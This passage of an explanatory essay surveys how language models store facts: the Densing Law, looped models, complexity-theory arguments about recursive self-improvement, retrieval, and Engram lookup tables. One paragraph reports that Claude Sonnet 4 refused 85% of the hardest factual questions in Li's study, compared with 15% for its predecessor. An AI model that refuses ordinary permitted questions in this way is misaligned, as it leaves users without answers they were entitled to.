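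Allen-Zhu and Li's controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and their capacity was lower than an ordinary model's by a factor of only 1.3. Developers can therefore increase how much factual knowledge a model can hold without a proportional increase in computation per word, although the computer still has to hold all the parameters in memory.

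### The Densing Law

The view that models must keep growing faces an obvious objection, which is that small models keep catching up with older large ones. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how fast. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a standard reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with four billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

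The method has two steps, because small reference models get most benchmark questions wrong and their scores reveal little. Xiao and colleagues trained six reference models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. Instead of scores, they measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. They fitted

loss = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

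where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other symbols are constants. They then used better-trained models to fit a second curve that converts loss into a benchmark score. Working backwards through both curves turns any model's score into an effective size, on the assumption that the reference model saw a trillion tokens of text.

The researchers measured the density of 29 open-weight models using five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density available had doubled about every 3.3 months. A later version of the study covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model one-eleventh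 the size of today's best open model can match it after a year.

The exact rate is doubtful. A 9B model with a density of 3 has an effective size of 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest reference model, so the result depends heavily on extrapolation. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks or train on similar questions.

The law also measures reductions in parameter count, which do not always reduce training compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the increase in density to more and better training data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. As Sturb and LawrenceC point out, density could rise just because developers keep using more compute to train small models. That would still be evidence against the claim that gains need larger models, but not against the claim that they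 need more compute.

### Do facts become denser too?

If the Densing Law applied to obscure facts, newer models would beat older ones of the same size on Li's questions. Li tested this with 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by fitting

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

so that β₂ measures the monthly improvement at a fixed size. A doubling of density every 3.5 months would mean a gain of about 1.3 points per month. The measured gain was 0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Li made the same calculation for published scores on standard benchmarks.

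| Test | Models | Monthly gain at fixed size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

The interval is consistent with slow progress. At its upper end, a year of improvements in methods would raise recall about as much as making the model 80% larger. The data rule out the rate implied by the Densing Law, under which a year of progress would be equivalent to making the model nearly eleven times as large.

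Li explains the contrast by dividing a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that support procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and those that handle language. Procedures can be compressed. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of four-digit numbers would have 81 million entries, but the method for long multiplication fits on a page. Storing a fact takes a minimum number of bits, however well the model is designed. If an institution could plausibly date from any of 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits. On this account, a model of fixed size could get much better at reasoning while its recall of obscure facts hardly changed.

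The theory sets a minimum number of bits for each fact, but nothing shows that today's models are close to that minimum. In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, models still stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after the researchers reduced each parameter to 8 bits, a quarter of the maximum. More repetition and better-labelled training data also let a model store more facts with the same number of parameters. The flat trend therefore shows that developers haven't made factual storage much more efficient since 2023. They may have had little reason to try, because few customers need obscure facts such as the founding years of minor museums.

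Li goes too far in saying that the result falsifies the Densing Law. Xiao and colleagues tested models on mathematics, code, logic and fairly well-known facts, and the table shows density rising for tests of that kind. Sturb and LawrenceC also point out that the law fails for Li's questions, but that Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover them.

### What survived an independent check

Sturb and LawrenceC reran the April analysis and found two serious problems. First, Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and this inflated the scores of small models that often guessed wrong. Removing this floor lowered the R² from 0.917 to 0.815. Second, Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of those about researchers, often because several people had the same name. With both problems fixed, the study's estimates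 of closed models' sizes shrank so much that they were no longer reliable.

They still found no time trend when they allowed for differences between developers and between model families, left out the landmark models, or scored the answers with or without the floor. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every variation.

Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before publication. The revised version fixes the scoring problem by dropping the penalty for wrong answers, and it excludes 89 flawed questions. The *IKP* page from AIMS, a Stanford lab, also includes the models' answers to individual questions, so other researchers can repeat the analysis.

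Refusals could still have hidden some progress, but they are unlikely to have hidden a large improvement. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and refused 15% of the questions in tier 5, while its successor, Sonnet 4, scored 51.1% and refused 85%. Sonnet 4 probably hadn't lost that much knowledge. If open-weight models had also become more cautious, Li's scoring would understate what the recent ones store. But the April version deducted points for wrong answers, which favours cautious models, and its trend was also flat.

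Several sources, including those Smith and colleagues cite, now support the finding that recall depends on model size. The evidence that recall hasn't improved over time is thinner, because Sturb and LawrenceC reused Li's questions and models, and the SimpleQA comparison covers only ten models.

### Reasoning with few stored facts

A looped model passes its input through the same layers several times, so it does more computation without having more parameters. If facts need room and reasoning mainly needs computation, looping should improve reasoning and leave storage unchanged. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, as the 2025 paper on a family of looped models called Ouro is titled, compares a 1.4B model that makes four passes with ordinary models, including Qwen3 4B:

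| Test | Looped 1.4B (%) | Ordinary 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.9 | 72.9 |
| BBH (logic and other reasoning puzzles) | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 |

The small model matched or beat the larger one at reasoning but fell behind on the test that needs the most knowledge. The two models had different training data, so looping may not explain all of these results.

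Controlled experiments support the same conclusion. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites earlier work in which looping did not change capacity, which stayed at about 2 bits per parameter. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compared models trained on the same data. A looped model scored within about a point of an ordinary model with 2.7 times as many parameters on mathematics and reading comprehension, but the larger model did better on knowledge and common sense. The looped model took more compute to train, so this is another case in which a gain needed more compute but not a larger model.

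Facts and reasoning are not cleanly separable, because most reasoning is about a particular subject. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a developer's report from November 2026, treats factual knowledge as a core ability even though the finished system can search for information. Its reasons are that complicated requests often require a model to combine several facts, and that a model needs some knowledge of a subject to write a good search query.

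Reasoning can also help a model recall a fact that it has stored but can't immediately produce, though not one that it never stored. Li compared 30 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking raised scores by 2.3 points on average. It helped most with questions of medium difficulty and not at all with the hardest tier.

How many facts a model needs to store to reason well therefore depends on the field. Mathematicians derive many results from a small stock of definitions and theorems, while historians and lawyers work with thousands of particulars that don't follow from one another. Karpathy's prediction that a small model could reason well and only lose some points for missing facts is more plausible for mathematics than for history or law.

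Li's questions also test only whether a model can produce an isolated fact, which is harder than recognising it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models acquire these two abilities at different points in training. A model that can't produce a founding year might still reject a wrong one, which could help it check its own work.

The questions also leave out most of what makes someone an expert. An experienced chemist has a sense of which reactions are likely to fail, and a good programmer can often guess where a bug is. This know-how isn't a single fact that takes 9 bits or a general method that fits on a page. The rapid gains on graduate-level science questions suggest that much of it can be compressed, but those questions are multiple-choice and have settled answers. Nobody has yet measured how many parameters it takes to store the rest.

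## Whether complexity theory rules out unlimited self-improvement

Storage measurements describe today's models, and better training methods might improve the results. Some people argue more generally that no fixed system, whatever its design, can contain all knowledge, so no system can improve itself forever. The theorems behind this argument are real, but they prove much less than people often claim.

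### Complexity as the length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string that repeats 01 a million times has very low complexity, because the instruction to print it fits on one line. The first million binary digits of π look random, but their complexity is also low, since a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs to describe most strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more.

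Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. The definition ignores the program's running time, which matters a great deal.

### A sequence that always does the opposite

The central theorem comes from Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* A predictor, in this setting, is a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next symbol. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and considers only sequences that some program can produce. The proof has three steps:

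1. Take any predictor p. Build a sequence by running p and always writing the opposite of its guess, so that p gets every symbol wrong.
2. A program that writes this sequence needs only a copy of p and a short routine that flips its answers. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the complexity of p and c is a small constant.
3. Suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It can't learn its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. It follows that K(p) > n − c.

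Suppose a predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 in a tie. Its opposite sequence is 101010…, a simple pattern, yet the predictor gets every symbol wrong. A programmer could add a rule for alternating symbols, but the new predictor would have its own opposite sequence. Guessing at random doesn't help either, because the sequence can always use the symbol that the predictor is less likely to guess.

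Legg describes a predictor that almost exactly reaches this limit. It has roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits and learns every sequence of complexity up to n. For n = 1,000, its size is about 1,020 bits plus a constant. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits and bases its predictions on one that agrees with the data so far. Most of its bits record how many of those programs produce output forever, a number that no general method can compute.

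### Simple predictors can learn complicated sequences

The theorem doesn't prevent a system from learning something more complex than itself, as another of Legg's results shows. A sequence that begins with a million coin tosses and continues with 0s forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no more mistakes once the coin tosses end. A slightly cleverer predictor can learn any endlessly repeated string, however long and random, by copying it from the data. The theorem's measure of a predictor's complexity includes only what is built in, not what the predictor learns later. The theorem rules out a simple predictor that learns *every* sequence up to a high complexity.

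The sequences that need a complex predictor are also very slow to produce. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate fast enough. The program only has to reach the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, from some point in the sequence on. For the 100th symbol, that limit is about 10^30 steps, roughly 60,000 times the estimate given earlier for GPT-4's training compute. But the simple predictor tries every program of up to n bits, so nobody could run it for long.

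Legg notes that the theorem still holds if complexity includes running time. If a predictor is fast, a sequence that contradicts each of its predictions can also be produced quickly. For example, anyone with a copy of a language model could run it and keep writing down words it didn't expect. The model would fail to predict that text, though it is hard to think of a useful task that resembles it.

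*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) use the same construction to show that, for any list of models that a program can generate, there is a computable task on which every model in the list fails infinitely often. The models in an endless bootstrapping chain form such a list if the chain follows a fixed procedure without outside input, even if the models keep growing. However, infinitely many failures can be rare. A model that fails on one input of each length fails on only one of the 10^50 strings of 50 digits. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that, with enough good training data and suitable algorithms, the probability of failure can be made arbitrarily small.

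Legg's last theorem shows that beyond some n, which he puts at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Otherwise, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find one and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which such a predictor can't have. A system would therefore get stuck if it required such a proof before replacing itself, but not if it tested its successors by experiment.

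### The closed-system argument

A related argument concerns systems that receive no information from outside. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked on a mailing list for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent without outside advice or an outside test of fitness. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes a Twitter thread that argues this is impossible:

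1. A more intelligent program predicts the world better.
2. A program that predicts better must be more complex.
3. No program can produce a program more complex than itself.

Therefore no program can produce a more intelligent one.

Premise 3 is nearly right. If a program runs without input or randomness, the instruction "run this program" describes its output, so the output can be more complex than the program by at most a constant. A description of the nth version in a series of self-improvements must also include n, which takes about log₂ n bits, or about 20 bits for the millionth version. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reports a proof of this kind by Mahoney and concludes that very little knowledge gain would be possible in practice.

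That conclusion depends on premise 2, which is false. As *Contra Anton* points out, a bad predictor can be very complex, because it takes many bits to specify all its mistakes. One commenter compares two ways to predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program can store a hundred measured positions and draw straight lines between them, or it can use a parabola with a starting position, a velocity and the Moon's gravity. The parabola is simpler and more accurate. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) also notes that a successor can be less complex than its predecessor if it compresses what the predecessor stored in several places.

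A narrower version of the argument works for a program that is already the shortest possible at its level of skill. Any better program must be at least as long, and the first program has almost no room for the code to produce one. But there is no reason to expect a program people wrote or a network they trained to be that short. The measurements behind the Densing Law suggest the opposite, since newer models keep matching older ones with far fewer parameters.

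### Yudkowsky's reply

AI alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of the argument in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). That version starts from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this for all others, and one that does it for every program up to size N must have a complexity of about N or more. This seems to imply that a system must take in complexity from outside before it can solve more problems.

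Yudkowsky replies that this does not follow, because high complexity is necessary for a solver but not sufficient. "Swallowing a bucket of random bits" raises a system's complexity without making it better at mathematics. Looking at the stars gives it information about where it is in the universe, which doesn't help much with mathematics either.

The bound is also only an upper limit. In principle, a program with 500 states might solve the halting problem for programs of up to about 500 states, but Yudkowsky would be astonished if any 500-state program solved it even for programs of up to 50. A system that far below its limit has plenty of room to improve without becoming more complex.

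Small programs can also produce very capable systems. Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe, in which life evolves, develops science and builds a civilisation across many galaxies. By definition, the whole civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits, however much mathematics it discovers. A single brain within it could have a far higher complexity, despite being worse at mathematics than the civilisation, because a description of that brain would have to specify where to find it.

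Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system still couldn't surpass such a civilisation at mathematics or work out, for example, the longest time that a 100-state program can run before stopping. His thought experiment defeats the argument from complexity, but it gives the civilisation unlimited memory and time to develop. It therefore doesn't show that a network can keep improving when everything it learns has to fit into the same parameters.

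### What changes when computation is limited

AlphaZero shows why running time matters. The rules of chess and the training program have a short description, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains little more information than they do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this measure misses what AlphaZero learned because it assumes unlimited computing power. The paper's alternative, epiplexity, measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. A rough estimate is the area between a model's training-loss curve and its final loss.

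They prove that computation can create information in a related sense. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit key into a million bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is only about that of the key and generator, but to an observer with limited computing time it contains nearly a million bits of information. That observer can't learn anything useful from this information because it can't find any pattern in the output.

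Their experiment separates learnable structure from apparent randomness. They took rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, and updated every cell 48 times by a rule that depends only on the cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as compute increased. All three rules have equally short descriptions, but only rule 54 produced a lot of learnable structure. Epiplexity measures how much a model learns, but what the model learns may not help with another task.

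Another objection to self-improvement is based on running time. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. A system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2 ≈ 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% of its own level.

Gwern replies that many hard problems are hard only if one demands a perfect answer in the worst case. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is famously hard, but researchers have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Gwern adds that Naam's calculation holds computing resources fixed, and that a system with more of them could solve harder design problems. This second reply partly supports the view that gains need more compute, but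 it doesn't follow that they need a larger model.

### Where a closed loop gets its direction

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) defend part of the closed-system argument but do not claim that self-improvement is impossible. A model that trains only to reproduce its predecessor's output can at best become an exact copy, so improvement requires some other standard, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker.

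Zenil and colleagues also show that a loop may need little outside data. In their simplest setup, which ignores sampling noise, each round mixes the model's output with data from a fixed outside source. The outside share can shrink towards zero and still correct the model, provided that it doesn't shrink too fast. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original gap between the model and the source remains after 99 rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the gap always remains.

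*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured the epiplexity, or learnable information, of problems that one language model wrote for another to solve. Repeated training on rewards alone did not produce sustained improvement, and the paper argues that self-play needs a mechanism to keep learnable information growing.

### A creator that must outrank its creation

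A very different theorem appears to rule out an endless chain of self-improvement. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) ranks programs using ordinals, numbers that continue past infinity. A program that prints nothing has rank 0, and a program that prints that program has rank 1. A program that runs forever and prints a program of every finite rank has rank ω, the first infinite rank, and a program that prints this one has rank ω + 1. A system's score is the lowest rank above those of all the programs it knows to have a rank.

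Suppose a system builds another without help, knows its creation's code, and knows that everything its creation believes is true. The creator can write a program that prints every ranked program its creation would ever name. This program ranks at least as high as the creation's score, and the creator knows that the program belongs on the scale, so the creator's score must be higher. The scores are ordinals, which can't decrease forever, so a chain of such systems must end. The first system limits all the later ones, as with the error floor for chains of students.

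Alexander notes that the theorem allows a creation to be faster and better at solving problems than its creator, and that the proof doesn't apply directly when two creators each keep part of the code secret from the other. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), an earlier and more formal treatment, includes the same exception for collaboration. The proof requires the creator to know that its creation believes only truths, which nobody knows about any trained language model. It also assumes that each system already knows every logical consequence of what it knows, whereas a real system could improve a great deal just by working out some of those consequences.

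### Hall's question about universal learners

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether there is a level of ability from which a learner can improve itself without limit. He called such a learner universal, by analogy with a universal computer, which can run any program. Many AI researchers dismissed the idea as the "bootstrap fallacy" because, for decades, self-improving programs had started well and then stalled.

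Hall gives three arguments against universality. First, chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI, and individual humans don't show runaway self-improvement either. Second, Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to open-ended learning, but both stalled. Third, any learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others. A stronger bias speeds up learning but restricts what the learner can discover.

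The last argument is weaker than it looks. No method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem, but the real world contains only some of those problems. In an essay for MIRI (2017), an AI safety research institute, Yudkowsky illustrates this with coin tosses. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule, uses

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

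After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 67%. A predictor specialized for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time does slightly better on that coin, but Laplace's rule does well on coins with any fixed bias. A learner can therefore become much more general while losing little accuracy.

On the other side, Hall cites Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours shorter ones. It can learn any computable pattern. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever-better approximations. However, Legg's theorem shows that an approximation that learns every pattern up to a higher complexity must itself be more complex.

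Hall also argues from evolution, which did not stall at single-celled life as one might have expected, and from the enormous gap between human technology and that of other apes. His favourite argument is that science has no apparent upper limit even though every scientist has one, so a machine that reproduced the scientific community could also improve without limit. Hall concludes that universality is possible, but that the average person may fall just short of it. He also concludes that a takeoff would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes a similar threshold for language models.

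Science, Hall's best example, is good evidence that improvement can continue for a very long time. But scientists run experiments, build instruments, train successors and store most of what they know in libraries. The example therefore supports unlimited improvement in a growing system with access to the world, and does not show what a single model of fixed size can do.

### The limits for a fixed number of parameters

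A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each has 2^(16 trillion) possible settings. That number is finite, so without other memory the model can't improve forever, but it is too large to help predict whether the model will stop improving after three rounds or three million.

Legg's limit is almost as remote. Once training ends, the same model has a complexity of at most about 16 trillion bits plus its code, so it can't learn all sequences much more complex than that. In practice, it would fail on far simpler sequences because it lacks the computing power to predict them. For example, a good encryption generator and its key might take only a few thousand bits to describe, billions of times fewer than the theorem's limit, but no practical predictor should do better than chance on the output.

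The closed-system argument holds for facts that don't follow from anything the model already has, such as how a particular coin landed. The measured capacity of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter limits how many such facts a model can store much more tightly than any of these theorems do.

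## Storing knowledge outside the model's main parameters

The limits on factual storage apply to facts that a model keeps in its parameters. The main reply to the storage argument is that a model can look facts up instead of storing them. A founding year takes about 9 bits in a network or on a disk, but data on a disk doesn't need to be trained in and isn't used to compute every word.

### How retrieval works

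In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input. Developers first split the documents into passages and build an index. A simple index records which words each passage contains. Other indexes store an embedding of each passage, which is a list of numbers computed by a small network so that passages about similar things get similar lists.

If a user asks when a certain museum opened, the steps are:

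1. The model writes a query, such as the museum's name and the word "opened".
2. The search program ranks the passages by how well they match the query.
3. The program copies the best few into the model's context, the text that the model can use as it writes.
4. The model answers from the question and the passages together.

The model's parameters don't change. If the date turns out to be wrong, an editor can correct the passage without retraining anything.

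*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) introduced RETRO, a model with retrieval built into the network. RETRO processes text in chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it finds similar chunks in a database, along with the text that followed them, and extra layers use both to help predict what comes next. The database held almost two trillion tokens, and a search took about 10 milliseconds. RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 while using one twenty-fifth as many parameters. Retrieval helped models of 150 million to 7 billion parameters about as much as making them ten times as large.

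Some of that gain came from copying, because test documents can share passages with the database. Borgeaud and colleagues removed close matches and measured performance at different levels of overlap. They concluded that RETRO both copied retrieved text and used it in more general ways.

Developers now usually teach a model to search after pretraining. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) taught a model to search during pretraining instead. They used a small model to insert search queries into ordinary documents, often just before a name, date or quantity, and added the results after each query. They then trained a new model to predict the documents and queries but not the results, so it learned to use the results without having to memorise them.

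With search, the researchers' 400-million-parameter model scored higher on average across eight sets of factual questions than SmolLM3-3B did without search, and it used about 6,700 times less pretraining compute. Because only the smaller model had search, the comparison mostly shows how much search helps. When both models received search results, the researchers' 1.4B model matched or beat a conventionally trained 3.3B model on all the knowledge tasks.

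The collection may not need to be very large. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them collections of different sizes. In the median case, a collection with one token per model parameter gave 91% of the largest observed gain. But RETRO kept improving as its database grew. The two experiments measured different things, and Singh's benchmarks may contain few questions that need a rare document.

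For models with at least 728 million parameters, searching their training data gave 72% to 92% of the gain from searching new documents. This fits the finding that models fail to store many facts that appear in their training text.

### A lookup table inside the model

Retrieval keeps knowledge as text, but a model can also look up knowledge stored in a form that only a network can use. Memory layers, an older design, compare the network's internal state with a large set of learned keys and read the values stored under the best matches. Engram, which DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, finds its entries using only the input text.

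*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how Engram works. Engram stores tables of vectors, lists of numbers that training adjusts like any other parameters. At each position, a fixed formula called a hash turns the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers in these tables. There are around 10^15 possible three-token sequences, far too many for each to have its own row, so different sequences sometimes share one. Engram looks up each sequence in eight tables because two sequences that share a row in one table are unlikely to share rows in the others.

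The same words can mean different things, so the network also has to decide how much of the retrieved vector to use. It calculates

α = σ(h·k / √d)

where h represents the context so far, k is calculated from the retrieved vectors, d is their length, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the retrieved information by α before adding it to its own calculation. After "the Milky Way", α should be high in an article about galaxies and lower in one about chocolate bars.

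Cheng and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on the same data, each with 3.8 billion active parameters. The first had no table. In the second, a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts. The third had a table of 18.5 billion parameters.

| | No table | 5.7B table | 18.5B table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles, %) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
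| MMLU (academic questions, %) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics, %) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, %) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts from a public database, %) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

When total size was held equal, the table helped more with reasoning than with recall. An ordinary model may need about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" names one particular person. Looking up the phrase in a table does some of that work in one step, which leaves more layers for the rest of the problem. By one measure of similarity, the fifth layer of the model with the smaller table resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without a table.

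When the researchers switched off the table in a trained model, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The loss is exaggerated because the model had never trained without the table, but much of its factual knowledge was evidently stored there. A separate model trained without a table recalled almost as many facts, so Engram mostly moved facts into the table rather than storing them in far fewer bits.

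This kind of storage needs little computation. The hash depends only on the text, so the computer can work out in advance which rows it will need. It can keep the table in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than memory on the graphics processor, and fetch the rows while earlier layers are running. Adding a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the test models by at most 2.8%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes sharing one pool of such memory among several machines.

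A table can't replace the rest of the network. For a fixed total size, Cheng and colleagues got the best results when the table made up about 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters, and larger shares eventually made the model worse.

DeepSeek has since put Engram in a released model, and *NGM* (2026) lists similar tables in other models, including Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 552 billion ordinary parameters and 196 billion in tables. Before post-training, it scored 42.3% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions. Two earlier DeepSeek models without tables scored 30.1% with 284 billion parameters and 55.2% with 1.6 trillion. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of size, a model without tables would score about 40% with 552 billion parameters and 44% with 748 billion, the new model's total including tables. This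 comparison is rough because the training data also changed, but it gives no sign that tables need far fewer parameters to store facts than the rest of the model does.

### The proposal for a small cognitive core

Karpathy expects small models to reason well if they train on better data, and he has proposed going further and removing most of the facts from them. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes a description of this "cognitive core" as a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

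In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said he wanted models to have less memory, so that they would have to look things up and would keep only "the algorithms for thought". He argued that people are bad at memorising, which forces them to find general patterns, while models memorise so easily that it probably distracts them. He said models are also large because they have to compress internet text, most of which is junk, and that this is mainly "memory work instead of cognitive work". He guessed that in 20 years a core of about a billion parameters could hold a very productive conversation and recognise when it needed to look up a fact.

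Karpathy added that the core would still need a basic curriculum of knowledge, because "you can't think in your head" if you look everything up. He also said it would probably have to learn from a much better model.

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that the most useful models will ever be superb reasoners with almost no general knowledge. He acknowledges that it is wasteful to calculate with parameters that store the kings of England when someone asks which email is most important. But people learn methods of reasoning from concrete examples, and a model that lost the examples might lose the methods too. Larger models also seem to form broader concepts. A small model may have a pattern of activity for "dog" where a large one also has patterns for "animal" and "pet".

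Experiments give mixed support to the idea that a model reasons better when it has less to memorise. Engram's gains on reasoning puzzles support it. But when Ponkshe and colleagues trained models to look facts up, the models remembered less and still reasoned no better without search than conventional ones. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models trained to search, because search results used part of their training compute and they saw less ordinary text.

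### What looking up does not replace

A model with a search tool still has to know what to search for. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 51% of a set of French trivia questions without search, and Qwen3.5-9B 47%. With the same search tool, Llama rose to 63% and Qwen to 79%. The study suggests that Qwen was better at writing queries. Searching more often doesn't guarantee a better score. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which gave every model the same search engine, the model with the best search score made fewer searches on average than other top models.

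Small models have the most to gain from searching, but they search less than large ones. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that a 1.7B model made 1.72 searches per question, compared with 3.02 for a 32B model, and often made up an answer instead. They then trained the small model to search for every fact it needed. The scores below measure how many words its answers shared with the correct ones.

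| Test | 1.7B, before training | 1.7B, trained to search | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Bamboogle | 50.6 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Frames | 15.2 | 25.2 | 36.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 3.2 | 10.0 | 21.0 |

The small model nearly caught up on HotpotQA and Bamboogle, which mostly need a short series of lookups, but it remained far behind on Frames and BrowseComp-Plus, which need longer and less obvious searches.

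Stored knowledge also helps a model judge when it can skip a search. Liu and colleagues let each model answer from memory the 5% of queries on which it was most confident. The 32B model's score fell by 0.3 points, while the small models' scores fell by 4.8 to 9 points, depending on their training.

A model can find the right passage and still give a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues gave a 1.7B model the passages that the 32B model had used to answer 926 questions correctly, and it still got about a quarter of them wrong. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports much worse results on questions that each model had failed to answer from memory. Even with a passage that contained the answer, a 7B model got 14.6% exactly right and a 360M model got none. Strict scoring may explain part of these low scores. Training also matters, since Ponkshe's 400M model learned to use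 what it found.

Connecting facts from different documents is harder. To find where a company's founder was born, a model can look up the founder and then the birthplace. But suppose one paper reports that a disease thickens the blood, and another, about nutrition, reports that a certain oil thins it. Someone who remembers both might think of the oil as a treatment. A model that has neither fact in its parameters can search for ways to thin blood, but it needs a reason to try that search, and no document states the connection. The benchmarks above don't test this, because their questions specify which connection to make.

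Lookups also take time. Suppose a task needs 200 facts, each search takes half a second and each result is 500 tokens long. If every search depends on the one before, the model waits 100 seconds and processes 100,000 extra tokens. This hardly matters for a single question but could matter a lot for a long chain of reasoning. Engram is much faster, but it can look up only short sequences of words that are already in the text.

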